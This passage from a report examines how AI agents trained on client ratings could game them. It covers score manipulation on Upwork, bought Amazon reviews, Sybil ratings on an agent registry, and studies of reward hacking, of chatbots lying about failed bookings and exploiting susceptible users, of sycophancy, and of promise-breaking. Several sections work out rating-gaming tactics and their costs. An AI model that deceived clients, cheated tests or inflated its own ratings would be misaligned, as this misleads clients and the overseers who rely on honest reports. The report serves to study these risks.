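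According to Upwork, the score otherwise leaves out contracts without client feedback, as well as contracts that end before any payment or feedback. Suppose an agent has 18 successful outcomes and two negative ones. Ignoring the extra weight for higher earnings, the formula gives these results:

| What the agent does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (18 − 2) / 20 | 80% |
| Completes 20 more successful jobs | (38 − 2) / 40 | 90% |
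| Stretches one happy client's contract over about 21 months | (25 − 2) / 27 | 85% |
| Cancels the two bad contracts before any payment or feedback | 18 / 18 | 100% |

Canceling two contracts in time therefore raises the score more than 20 good jobs do. A long contract is better evidence of quality because the client keeps paying, but an agent could spread a week's work over several months.

Upwork also ignores feedback from clients it has flagged for poor collaboration, and it uses freelancers' feedback to identify these clients. This protects freelancers from abusive clients, but a company with thousands of agents could have them all complain about strict clients. If Upwork then flagged those clients, their low ratings would no longer count toward the agents' scores.

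Part of the score still depends on private feedback that freelancers can't see. This includes the client's reason for ending the contract and, in Upwork's 2025 description, how likely the client is to recommend the freelancer on a scale from 0 to 10. But freelancers can now see which contracts helped or hurt their score, and a warning mark can indicate that a client's private feedback differs from the public rating. An agent could use that mark to learn which clients praise it in public but criticize it in private.

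Upwork's *Job Success Score Update* (2023) announced that public feedback would count for more, so that freelancers could more easily connect their scores to their results. This change probably helps honest freelancers improve, but it also gives more weight to the ratings that clients are most likely to inflate.

### Buying reviews from real customers

A common defense against fake ratings is to accept them only from people who have bought something. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) shows how sellers on Amazon got around it. Sellers advertised their products in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product on Amazon and posted a five-star review, and the seller then reimbursed them through PayPal. Amazon labeled the review a "Verified Purchase" because the purchase was real. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid reviewers a commission,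 which averaged $6.24.

The researchers tracked the groups between March and October 2020. On an average day they found about 23 groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. Research assistants used the search terms in the posts to find about 1,500 of the products on Amazon. They recorded when each seller started and stopped recruiting reviewers, and the researchers compared the products' ratings and sales before, during and after that period.

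After recruiting began, average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during this period, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that the reviews caused the extra sales. But He and colleagues used a temporary change in Amazon's policy on deleting reviews to isolate the effect of the manipulation, and found that the manipulation increased sales substantially.

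The evidence is mostly against the argument that buying reviews is justified because a good new product needs a few ratings before anyone will try it. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell below their starting level, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Among products on sale for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of ratings were one star two months later. Some buyers may have been punishing a product for falling short of its inflated rating, but that would still mean the reviews had misled them.

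Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, compared with 23% for products whose sellers the researchers hadn't seen recruiting reviewers. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and most recruiting campaigns lasted less than a month. The products still ranked higher in search results two months after recruiting ended. Deleted reviews were about as likely as the others to come from verified purchases, so the verified-purchase label did little to distinguish them.

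Buying a rating this way still costs something. If c is the cost of supplying the product, p its price, f the platform's fee as a share of the price, and k the reviewer's commission, the seller pays

cost per review = c + f·p + k

The refund mostly cancels out, because the seller has just received the same money through the platform. For a physical product, c is often the largest part of the cost, but it is close to zero for an agent that can build a simple website with a few cents' worth of computing. If the platform's fee is 10%, a fake $100 job with a $6.24 commission costs about $16. The agent in the table could buy its 20 extra successful jobs for about $325.

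The platform would record 20 acceptances, 20 full payments and 20 five-star ratings, so a reward combining all three would offer no protection. The fee would deter some manipulation, especially if larger jobs count for more, because they also cost more to fake. An operator could avoid paying commissions by running the client accounts itself.

### Penalties for fake reviews

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* reports that the rule bans offering refunds in exchange for positive reviews, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The ban seems to cover both the Amazon refunds and an agent that offers a client money back for five stars.

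The FTC sent ten unnamed companies its first warning letters under the rule on December 22, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025). In 2026 it settled with TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller. National Law Review reports allegations that TruHeight offered incentives for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. On May 11, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed home-repair business that allegedly employed no technicians. The complaint alleges that the owner, employees and relatives reviewed fake local companies and that the business bought more reviews, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026).

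DLA Piper (2025) reports that the FTC also vacated its settlement order with Rytr, whose AI writing assistant included a tool for generating consumer reviews. This may matter less than it seems, because the Amazon sellers were paying for accounts with a history of real purchases and had no shortage of text.

Even rare penalties could deter a company that took them into account. If a fake review earned a seller $20, a penalty of $53,088 would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it was above about 1 in 2,650. But the Facebook groups alone carried about 13,000 requests a day. If each request led to one review, regulators would have to penalize about five reviews a day to reach that rate. They wouldn't need a separate lawsuit for each review, since one can cover many, but there are still few known actions under the rule.

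### Which limits would bind an agent

The freelancer who canceled after 20 hours of work gave up a large part of a week's income. An agent's operator would also lose the payment but might have spent only a few dollars on computing.

Suppose an agent trained only on its score would satisfy 80 of its next 100 clients, and all of them would leave feedback. Upwork's formula would give it 60%. Now suppose it can tell from clients' messages who is unhappy, and cancels in time on 15 of the 20 dissatisfied clients and, by mistake, on 8 of the 80 satisfied ones. Its score becomes

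(72 − 5) / 77 ≈ 87%

The agent's work is no better, and 23 clients have lost time and must find someone else. A freelancer who did this at 20 hours per contract would have worked 460 hours for nothing.

A human freelancer also has time to negotiate with only a few difficult clients, but an agent could propose a new contract to every client when that client seems happiest. The clients would still have to agree, and they might become suspicious if every agent asked. Recruiting fake customers is harder to automate, because the Amazon sellers looked for people in the United States with established accounts. An agent with a budget could pay such people, but it couldn't easily create years of purchase history.

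Freelancers may fear a ban because they have spent years building up one account and have no other source of income. If a developer trains an agent on each job separately, a ban next month doesn't affect today's reward, so the agent has no reason to avoid a ban. The agent's operator does have a reason, because a single ban could stop thousands of jobs if they all run through the same account. To make the agent cautious too, the developer would have to reduce its reward whenever it broke a rule, even if the platform didn't notice.

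Agents may also be easier to catch than freelancers. Many of the FindWork freelancers made their demands through the platform's own message system, which software could now search for such demands. A developer can also read all of an agent's messages, but can't review a freelancer's phone calls. But an agent trained with such checks could learn to make the same demand in vaguer terms.

### Does a secret formula slow training?

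The freelancers in Rahman's study had to guess what the score measured before they could try to raise it. An AI agent in training doesn't need to guess, because the update rule reinforces any behavior that raises the score. The agent could learn to cancel doubtful contracts even if neither it nor its developer knew why doing so raised the score.

Secrecy mainly hurts people because they see so few results. Suppose a tactic raises a hidden ten-point score by half a point, and scores on single jobs typically vary by two points. The sample-size formula used earlier becomes

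n = 7.85 · 2 · 2² / 0.5² ≈ 250

jobs with the tactic and as many without it. At the average pace that Siddiq and Zhang found on Upwork, a freelancer would need almost 60 years. An agent that finished 200 jobs a day would need two and a half days. If the platform added enough random noise to double the variation, the agent would need ten days.

Noise would also make it harder for the agent to learn to do better work, because the same formula scores both honest improvements and tricks. Frequently changing the criteria has a similar drawback. To make a trick useless before the agent learns it, the platform would have to change the criteria faster than the agent learns, and the score would then be a poor guide to good work too.

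Keeping the scoring formula secret could help more against tactics that an agent is unlikely to discover by chance, because training can only reinforce what the agent tries. Few agents would happen to stretch a small job past 90 days, and the benefit would arrive long after the decision. A language model that has read Upwork's help pages could try it on the first job. Secrecy would stop a model from learning the tactic this way, although it may know similar tricks from other platforms. No published experiment appears to have measured how much secrecy helps.

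A developer can get stronger protection by using the score only to evaluate the finished agent. That protection weakens if the developer tests many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one, because selecting this way also favors versions that happen to cancel more contracts or bargain harder over ratings.

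## Ratings of AI agents on a public blockchain registry

Since January 2026, anyone has been able to rate AI agents through ERC-8004, a public system on the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers, so nobody can quietly edit or delete an entry. People add entries through accounts called wallets and pay a small fee, called gas, for each entry. They can create as many wallets as they like without giving a name, so one party can easily pose as many independent people. Accounts used this way are called Sybil accounts.

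### Who can rate an agent

The first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), proposed three registries to help agents from different companies find and trust one another. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores feedback. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as rerunning a job to test the agent's result. These checks would be the best evidence in the three registries, but Chain.Love warns in its *ERC-8004*, a version of the software for another blockchain, that this part of the standard is still under revision.

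According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a feedback record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's wallet address, a numerical value and labels such as "quality" or "speed." It can also link to a longer report, which may include proof of payment. Reviewers can withdraw their feedback, but the withdrawal stays visible.

In the first draft, an agent had to authorize a client before the client could rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's website kept this rule, with the caveat that Sybil attacks "are still possible" and could inflate the reputation of fake agents. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, one commenter argued for dropping the rule because it discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil accounts. The rule would also have let agents refuse authorization to clients who seemed likely to complain. The live version omits it, so any wallet can rate any agent, except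 wallets registered as the agent's owner or operator.

RNWY's *Why AI Agents Need Watchtowers* (2026) reports that the designers considered requiring proof of payment but didn't want to tie the standard to one payment system. They expected other services to filter the feedback. Davide Crapis, one of the designers, has proposed "watchtowers," which would test agents and post the results as ratings. One watchtower already checks whether agents' web addresses respond, but that is much easier to automate than judging a translation or a logo. RNWY sells reputation tools for agents, so it has an interest in the problem.

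### Who left the ratings

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identity and feedback records on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from launch to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. They found no live validation registry.

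A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees (gas), so the researchers looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing where that money came from. They identified the wallet that first funded each reviewer, then the wallet that first funded that one, and so on. If several reviewers' trails led back to the same wallet, the researchers flagged those reviewers as a Sybil group.

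| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Reviewers can share a funder without working together. The method ignores money from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but a cryptocurrency exchange can send coins to its customers from an ordinary wallet. Two strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange could then look like a Sybil group, so the flagged shares may be too high.

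The reviewers' behavior is stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. On BSC, 20 wallets with the same funder left 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain.

But coordinated ratings aren't always meant to make agents look good. Nearly three quarters of the ratings from those 20 BSC wallets were exactly 70. Removing flagged ratings typically raised a BSC agent's score by 9.1 points if it still had other ratings, but lowered the typical score on Ethereum by 11.0 points. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the Ethereum agents that had a valid file and listed a service, and removing their ratings lowered the typical score in this group by 15.9 points. This is what one would expect if some operators were promoting agents that had something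 to sell.

### Why the scores are unreliable

The registry's scores don't share a scale. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* recommends recording quality from 0 to 100, response time in milliseconds and revenue in dollars, all in the same field. An agent with quality ratings of 90 and 95 and a revenue entry of 1,600 has an average score of 595. If a developer trained an agent on the raw average, response time entries would reward it for being slow. Filtering by label doesn't fully solve this, because Xiong and colleagues found that some reviewers used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others used it for scores out of 100.

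Very little of the feedback is tied to a transaction. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of the records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents there commonly accept. The others could have paid in some other way or used a free service, so their feedback isn't necessarily fake, but people reading the registry can't tell whether it is.

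Manipulation is also extremely cheap. The registry accepts almost any number, positive or negative, so one rating can move an average anywhere. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, an attacker submits the value

v = (n + 1) · τ − n · m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that down to zero.

Limiting values to a maximum, v_max, stops this trick, but an attacker can still add perfect scores. The number needed is

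k = n · (τ − m) / (v_max − τ)

rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two scores of 100 to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on each blockchain needs just one, which costs $0.0027 in gas on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. At the Base price, a dollar buys about 370 ratings. An agent that had access to a wallet and was trained on these scores could learn to create new wallets and rate itself.

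The registry's designers already warn against using the raw average, and its summary function requires users to choose which reviewers to count. But to choose well, users need to know which reviewers are honest. Quicknode gives less weight to wallets with little history, but a history is easy to produce. Most of the 80 wallets on Base had made exactly eight transactions before they left their ratings.

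### How much a platform's checks would help

A labor platform that verifies identity and payment avoids many of these problems. Every client fills in the same form, so the scores at least share a scale, and a value like −155,000 can't be entered. Each rating is also tied to a paid job, although Amazon sellers have bought fake reviews through real purchases.

Payment checks help mainly by making fake ratings more expensive. By the earlier estimate, faking a $100 job costs an operator about $16, roughly 6,000 times the cost of a rating on Base. If every job counts equally, the formula above shows that an agent with 20 ratings needs 30 fake jobs to raise its average from 4.5 to 4.8 stars, at a total cost of about $490. An agent with 1,000 ratings would need 1,500 fake jobs for the same increase, at a cost of about $24,000. Payment checks therefore protect long records much better than short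 ones, but new agents have the most to gain from a few good ratings.

Attacking a competitor can be cheaper. Two one-star ratings would lower the average of an agent with 20 ratings from 4.8 stars to below 4.5. The attacker would have to hire the agent twice at full price, for a total of $200, but would get two pieces of work in return.

Identity checks make it harder to create the client accounts needed for fake ratings. A platform also has access to bank account and device data, which probably identify Sybil groups more reliably than the first funder of a wallet does. But outsiders could study ERC-8004 because its records are public. A developer who trains on a private platform's ratings has to trust the platform's checks, even though the platform earns a fee on every fake job it fails to detect.

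### Penalizing merchants for complaints

Even a verified client can believe a false claim. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty for platforms that can count complaints but can't check whether sellers' claims are true. They tested it in a simulated marketplace where language models wrote product listings as merchants. Each merchant saw some of a product's true features along with its rivals' listings, and could add claims of its own. An added claim counted as false if the product's full catalog record didn't support it.

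Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the added claims were false, depending on the model, even though the merchants' prompt included an instruction to be honest. Language models acting as buyers strongly preferred listings with invented features.

Each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, and merchants with better reputations sell more. After each round, the platform lowers the reputation by

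penalty = c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the highest complaint rate that carries no penalty, and c scales the penalty. The term λr makes the penalty larger for trusted merchants, because buyers check those merchants' claims less carefully. Yang and colleagues set τ to about 7.5%, slightly above the rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and λ to about 3.6. A merchant with a 7% complaint rate therefore loses nothing. At a 17.5% complaint rate, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one whose reputation is close to zero.

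The penalty protected buyers by moving sales away from merchants who lied. Honest merchants kept all their sales with the forgiveness threshold and 89% without it. But the penalty alone barely changed how often merchants made false claims.

False claims fell substantially only when the software also gave merchants a note after their reputation dropped. The note told them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt them, without mentioning honesty. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the open models Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and by 17 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are closed models. When it didn't stay in memory, merchants resumed making false claims once their reputation recovered.

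Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, because lying had lost them sales. The note itself may explain more of the change, since their main comparison had no group that received it without the penalty. They also report that showing the note every round made merchants more honest even when lying carried no penalty.

These merchants only read about their losses in a prompt. If a developer trained them on sales, the penalty might work without a note, because the update rule would make claims that lost sales less probable. But training could also teach an agent to lie as much as it could while staying under the threshold. When the researchers told models to do this, the models misjudged how much they could lie, made false claims 47–77% of the time and lost their reputations. An agent with thousands of attempts could learn the limit. The researchers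 calculate that an agent that exploited the threshold perfectly would cause consumer harm of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.125 if mistaken complaints were four times as common.

The penalty also can't deter problems that buyers don't notice. An agent that left the security flaw from the earlier example in every website would draw complaints from only 3% of its clients, well below the 7.5% that the platform allows without penalty.

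### When agents see a cheat accepted

If a platform accepts bad work, other agents may copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see how this happens. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They could submit correct code anyway or report the test. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

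When working alone, 7% of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. When a sentence added to the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. After seeing that a teammate's cheating submission had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

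Rejecting the cheat reduced copying, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated too. In another, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a working method, and that a rejection takes away only the permission.

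The cheating partly carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, no agent copied the cheat, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

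The experiments probably overstate the temptation to cheat on a labor platform, because honest code could never pass the faulty test, while honest freelance work usually gets paid. But if agents can read one another's finished jobs, a single automatic payment for bad work could spread the shortcut behind it without further training. A platform could reduce this risk by removing rejected work from the shared record, since other agents could still see the method if the work were only labeled "rejected".

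## Language models trained on user approval

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who adapted to ratings, or from AI agents that only read about their incentives in a prompt. Researchers and companies have also trained language models directly on users' approval, which is close to training an agent on client ratings. Chatbot users click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, much as clients rate a finished job.

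### Training on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment on this kind of training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had it chat with users simulated by a language model.

In each round of training, the chatbot held new conversations with the simulated users, who rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignored the rest. The training software then made the chatbot's answers in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and its answers in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. The next round began with the updated chatbot.

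The researchers did this for four kinds of conversation, in which users wanted help with a booking, support with a personal problem, advice about a risky choice, or an opinion on a political question. Harmful behavior increased in all four, usually within a few rounds, even though the highest-scoring answers often went against the chatbot's safety training.

### Bookings that failed

In the booking task, the user wanted a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or tickets to an event. One simulated user wanted three tickets to *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary. The chatbot asked for the details and then sent a command to an outside program, which returned an error. The user saw only the chatbot's next message, not the command or the error.

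Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so training taught it not to. It often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. It also learned to ask for more information, as if it had never tried to book.

An agent on a labor platform would have many similar opportunities, because clients rarely see the commands it runs. It could run a website's tests, see three of them fail and report that everything works. Suppose a client gives two stars for an honest report of failure, five for a claimed success, and one if they discover the lie before rating. If q is the chance of discovery, lying earns a higher average rating when

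5 · (1 − q) + 1 · q > 2

which is true for any q below 75%. If the client gave four stars for the honest report, lying would pay only when q was below 25%. Clients who punish an agent for bad news therefore make it much more profitable to lie to them.

The task probably gave lying a bigger advantage than it would have in practice. The booking program always failed, so the chatbot could never earn a good rating by completing a booking. The error message also included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which discouraged the obvious honest answer of offering to try again later. Real users might also be more forgiving than the simulated ones. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to lie about its work, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen on a real platform.

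### Singling out a few users

Not everyone who asks a chatbot for support wants to hear that their harmful habit is fine, so Williams and colleagues ran versions of the support task in which most users rewarded sound advice and only a small group rewarded encouragement of the habit. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

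So few users could have so much influence partly because the researchers counted only the top 6.25% of conversations as thumbs up. If the susceptible 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to 32% of the positive examples. A developer who trains only on five-star jobs with enthusiastic reviews could give a small group of clients similar influence.

Whether it pays to exploit a small group also depends on whether the model can recognize its members. Let g be the group's share of users, G the rating that a harmful answer gains with them, and L the rating it loses with everyone else. A model that can't tell users apart does better with the harmful answer only if

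g · G > (1 − g) · L

With g at 2%, the gain G would have to be more than 49 times the loss. If the model can recognize the group, G only has to be positive.

In the main experiment, the chatbot received notes that described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on it. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, and the chatbot still learned to exploit the users who liked red. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only through the conversation. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Hiding a client's profile and rating history from an agent would therefore offer limited protection if the two can still exchange messages.

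Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A platform that tested an agent on a few hundred typical clients could easily miss this kind of behavior too.

### Filtering the training data

Williams and colleagues used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to find harmful conversations and remove them from the positive examples. One version of this filter gave the second model a list of principles, another had it grade harm on a five-point scale, and a third used the conversations it rejected as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best across the four tasks.

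In the booking task, the filter could stop the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. The second model still let many of these conversations through, even though it could see the error and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

Filtering failed differently in the support and political tasks. The second model removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn to produce harmful answers from the borderline ones that remained.

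The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. This didn't reduce the harmful behavior much in the support task, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data, but it did improve the chatbot's benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores might conclude that the problem was gone.

A developer could catch some lies without another model's judgment. A simple program could compare the agent's claim that a booking succeeded with the log, and reduce the reward if the two didn't match. But the log wouldn't show whether the agent asked about the weather to give helpful advice or to avoid a low rating.

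The chatbot was a small model from 2024, with 8 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behavior with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, also small by current standards. A stronger model might find subtler ways to influence users, but better safety training might also make it more resistant to learning harmful behavior. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to produce more harm than short conversations did. So the experiment shows little about what an agent might learn over a freelance job lasting weeks.

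### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

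OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

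A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward is

R = (1 − w) · primary + w · thumbs

and a flattering answer loses 0.2 on the primary signal but gains 0.3 on thumbs. Flattery then raises the total only if w is above 0.4. If w starts at 0.3 and each of two changes adds 0.08, neither change would make flattery pay by itself, since w would reach only 0.38. Together they bring w to 0.46, and training starts to reinforce flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights. But a developer who combines client ratings with automated tests could cross a similar threshold without noticing.

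Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It decided to release the model because the users who tried it liked it, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

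The A/B tests were a weak check because they relied partly on the same kind of user approval that the updated model was trained on. If flattery earns more thumbs-up ratings in training, it will probably earn more in the test too. For the same reason, higher client ratings are weak evidence that an agent has improved if its developer trained it on client ratings.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Flattery is fairly easy to notice because it appears in the model's answers. An agent that had learned to skip security checks could probably keep doing so for much longer before anyone noticed a pattern.

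The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. But the episode makes the simulated results more credible, because it happened with real users and at a company that already combined several rewards and tested its models before release. In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

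### Asking for the rating later

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that could see the features and prices of three products. The simulated customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, but had to ask the assistant which products met it. The customer then bought one product or none.

The researchers measured the real benefit, U, separately from the customer's satisfaction. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable purchase,

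U = price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid

so a customer who paid $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 got 0.8.

In the first version, the customer gave feedback right after the conversation. As training went on, satisfaction rose but the real benefit fell. For one model, Llama-2-7b, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit was −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

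In the second version, another model simulated what happened after the purchase, such as the customer finding out whether the television really had 8K resolution. The customer gave feedback only after that. Satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the average benefit rose to 0.18. The assistant could still make a product sound better than it was, but this didn't change the product's features, so it couldn't change the result of the simulation. The simulation didn't have to be very good, since the benefit still averaged 0.12 when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself.

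Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants on 200 people. The participants rated the assistant once before they learned whether their purchase met the requirement and once afterward.

| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
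| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a platform that collected only those would have found no difference between the two assistants. With the assistant trained on delayed feedback, people who gave higher first ratings also tended to benefit more, but there was no significant correlation with the assistant trained on immediate ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the immediate rating stopped indicating how much people benefited once an assistant was trained on it.

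Both assistants learned from simulated customers, and the people in the study bought imaginary products. The outcomes were also easy to simulate, because a table listed every product's features. To simulate what happens to a client's website, a model would have to detect a security flaw that everyone else had missed. A developer training an agent on freelance work would therefore often have to wait for the real consequences.

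Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much a rating can miss if the client waits N periods before giving it. With a discount factor of γ, as in the earlier model of Mechanical Turk requesters, the consequences that the client hasn't seen yet can account for at most a share

γ^(N+1)

of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With a γ of 0.99 per day, that share is about 86% after 14 days and 2.5% after a year. This is a worst case, and most defects would show up earlier. But a two-week review leaves plenty of room for a bad outcome that the client hasn't seen.

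Delaying the rating also works only if the client eventually learns what happened. If a chatbot falsely claims to have booked a flight, the traveler will discover the lie at the airport and a later rating would punish the chatbot, but a traveler who stays home because of the weather may never find out. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing likewise learned nothing new before their second rating. An agent trained on delayed ratings might therefore lie less but discourage clients from attempting anything that could go wrong. It could also prepare excuses in advance, for example by warning the client that the hosting company is unreliable.

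### Models that aim for the grader's approval

The chatbot and the shopping assistant could have learned their tricks without any concept of a rating. A more capable model can also work out what its grader probably rewards and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The grader can be any process that scores the model's work.

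Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), by one of the study's authors, gives examples that show the difference. In one, a well-known AI learned to spin a boat in circles for points, hacking its reward without any idea of what a reward was. In another, a model could fake a passing test but decides not to, only because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward even though it does the right thing.

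These two motives for good behavior look the same until the model's beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues therefore took two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

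gap = P(style A | grader wants A, users want B) − P(style A | grader wants B, users want A)

where P is the share of programs written in style A. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader over the users.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership. So the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

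The choices on which the grader's preferences conflicted with users' were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, and would hardly harm anyone. The more worrying result comes from a test in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

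The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents. The belief that the grader valued honesty therefore accounted for most of the difference. This is partly encouraging, since it suggests that rewarding honesty could have a large effect on such a model. But the model might stop being honest on jobs where it thinks nobody is checking.

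*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was a project for a training course, so it's weak evidence against the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward.

### Why varied jobs could favor reward-seeking

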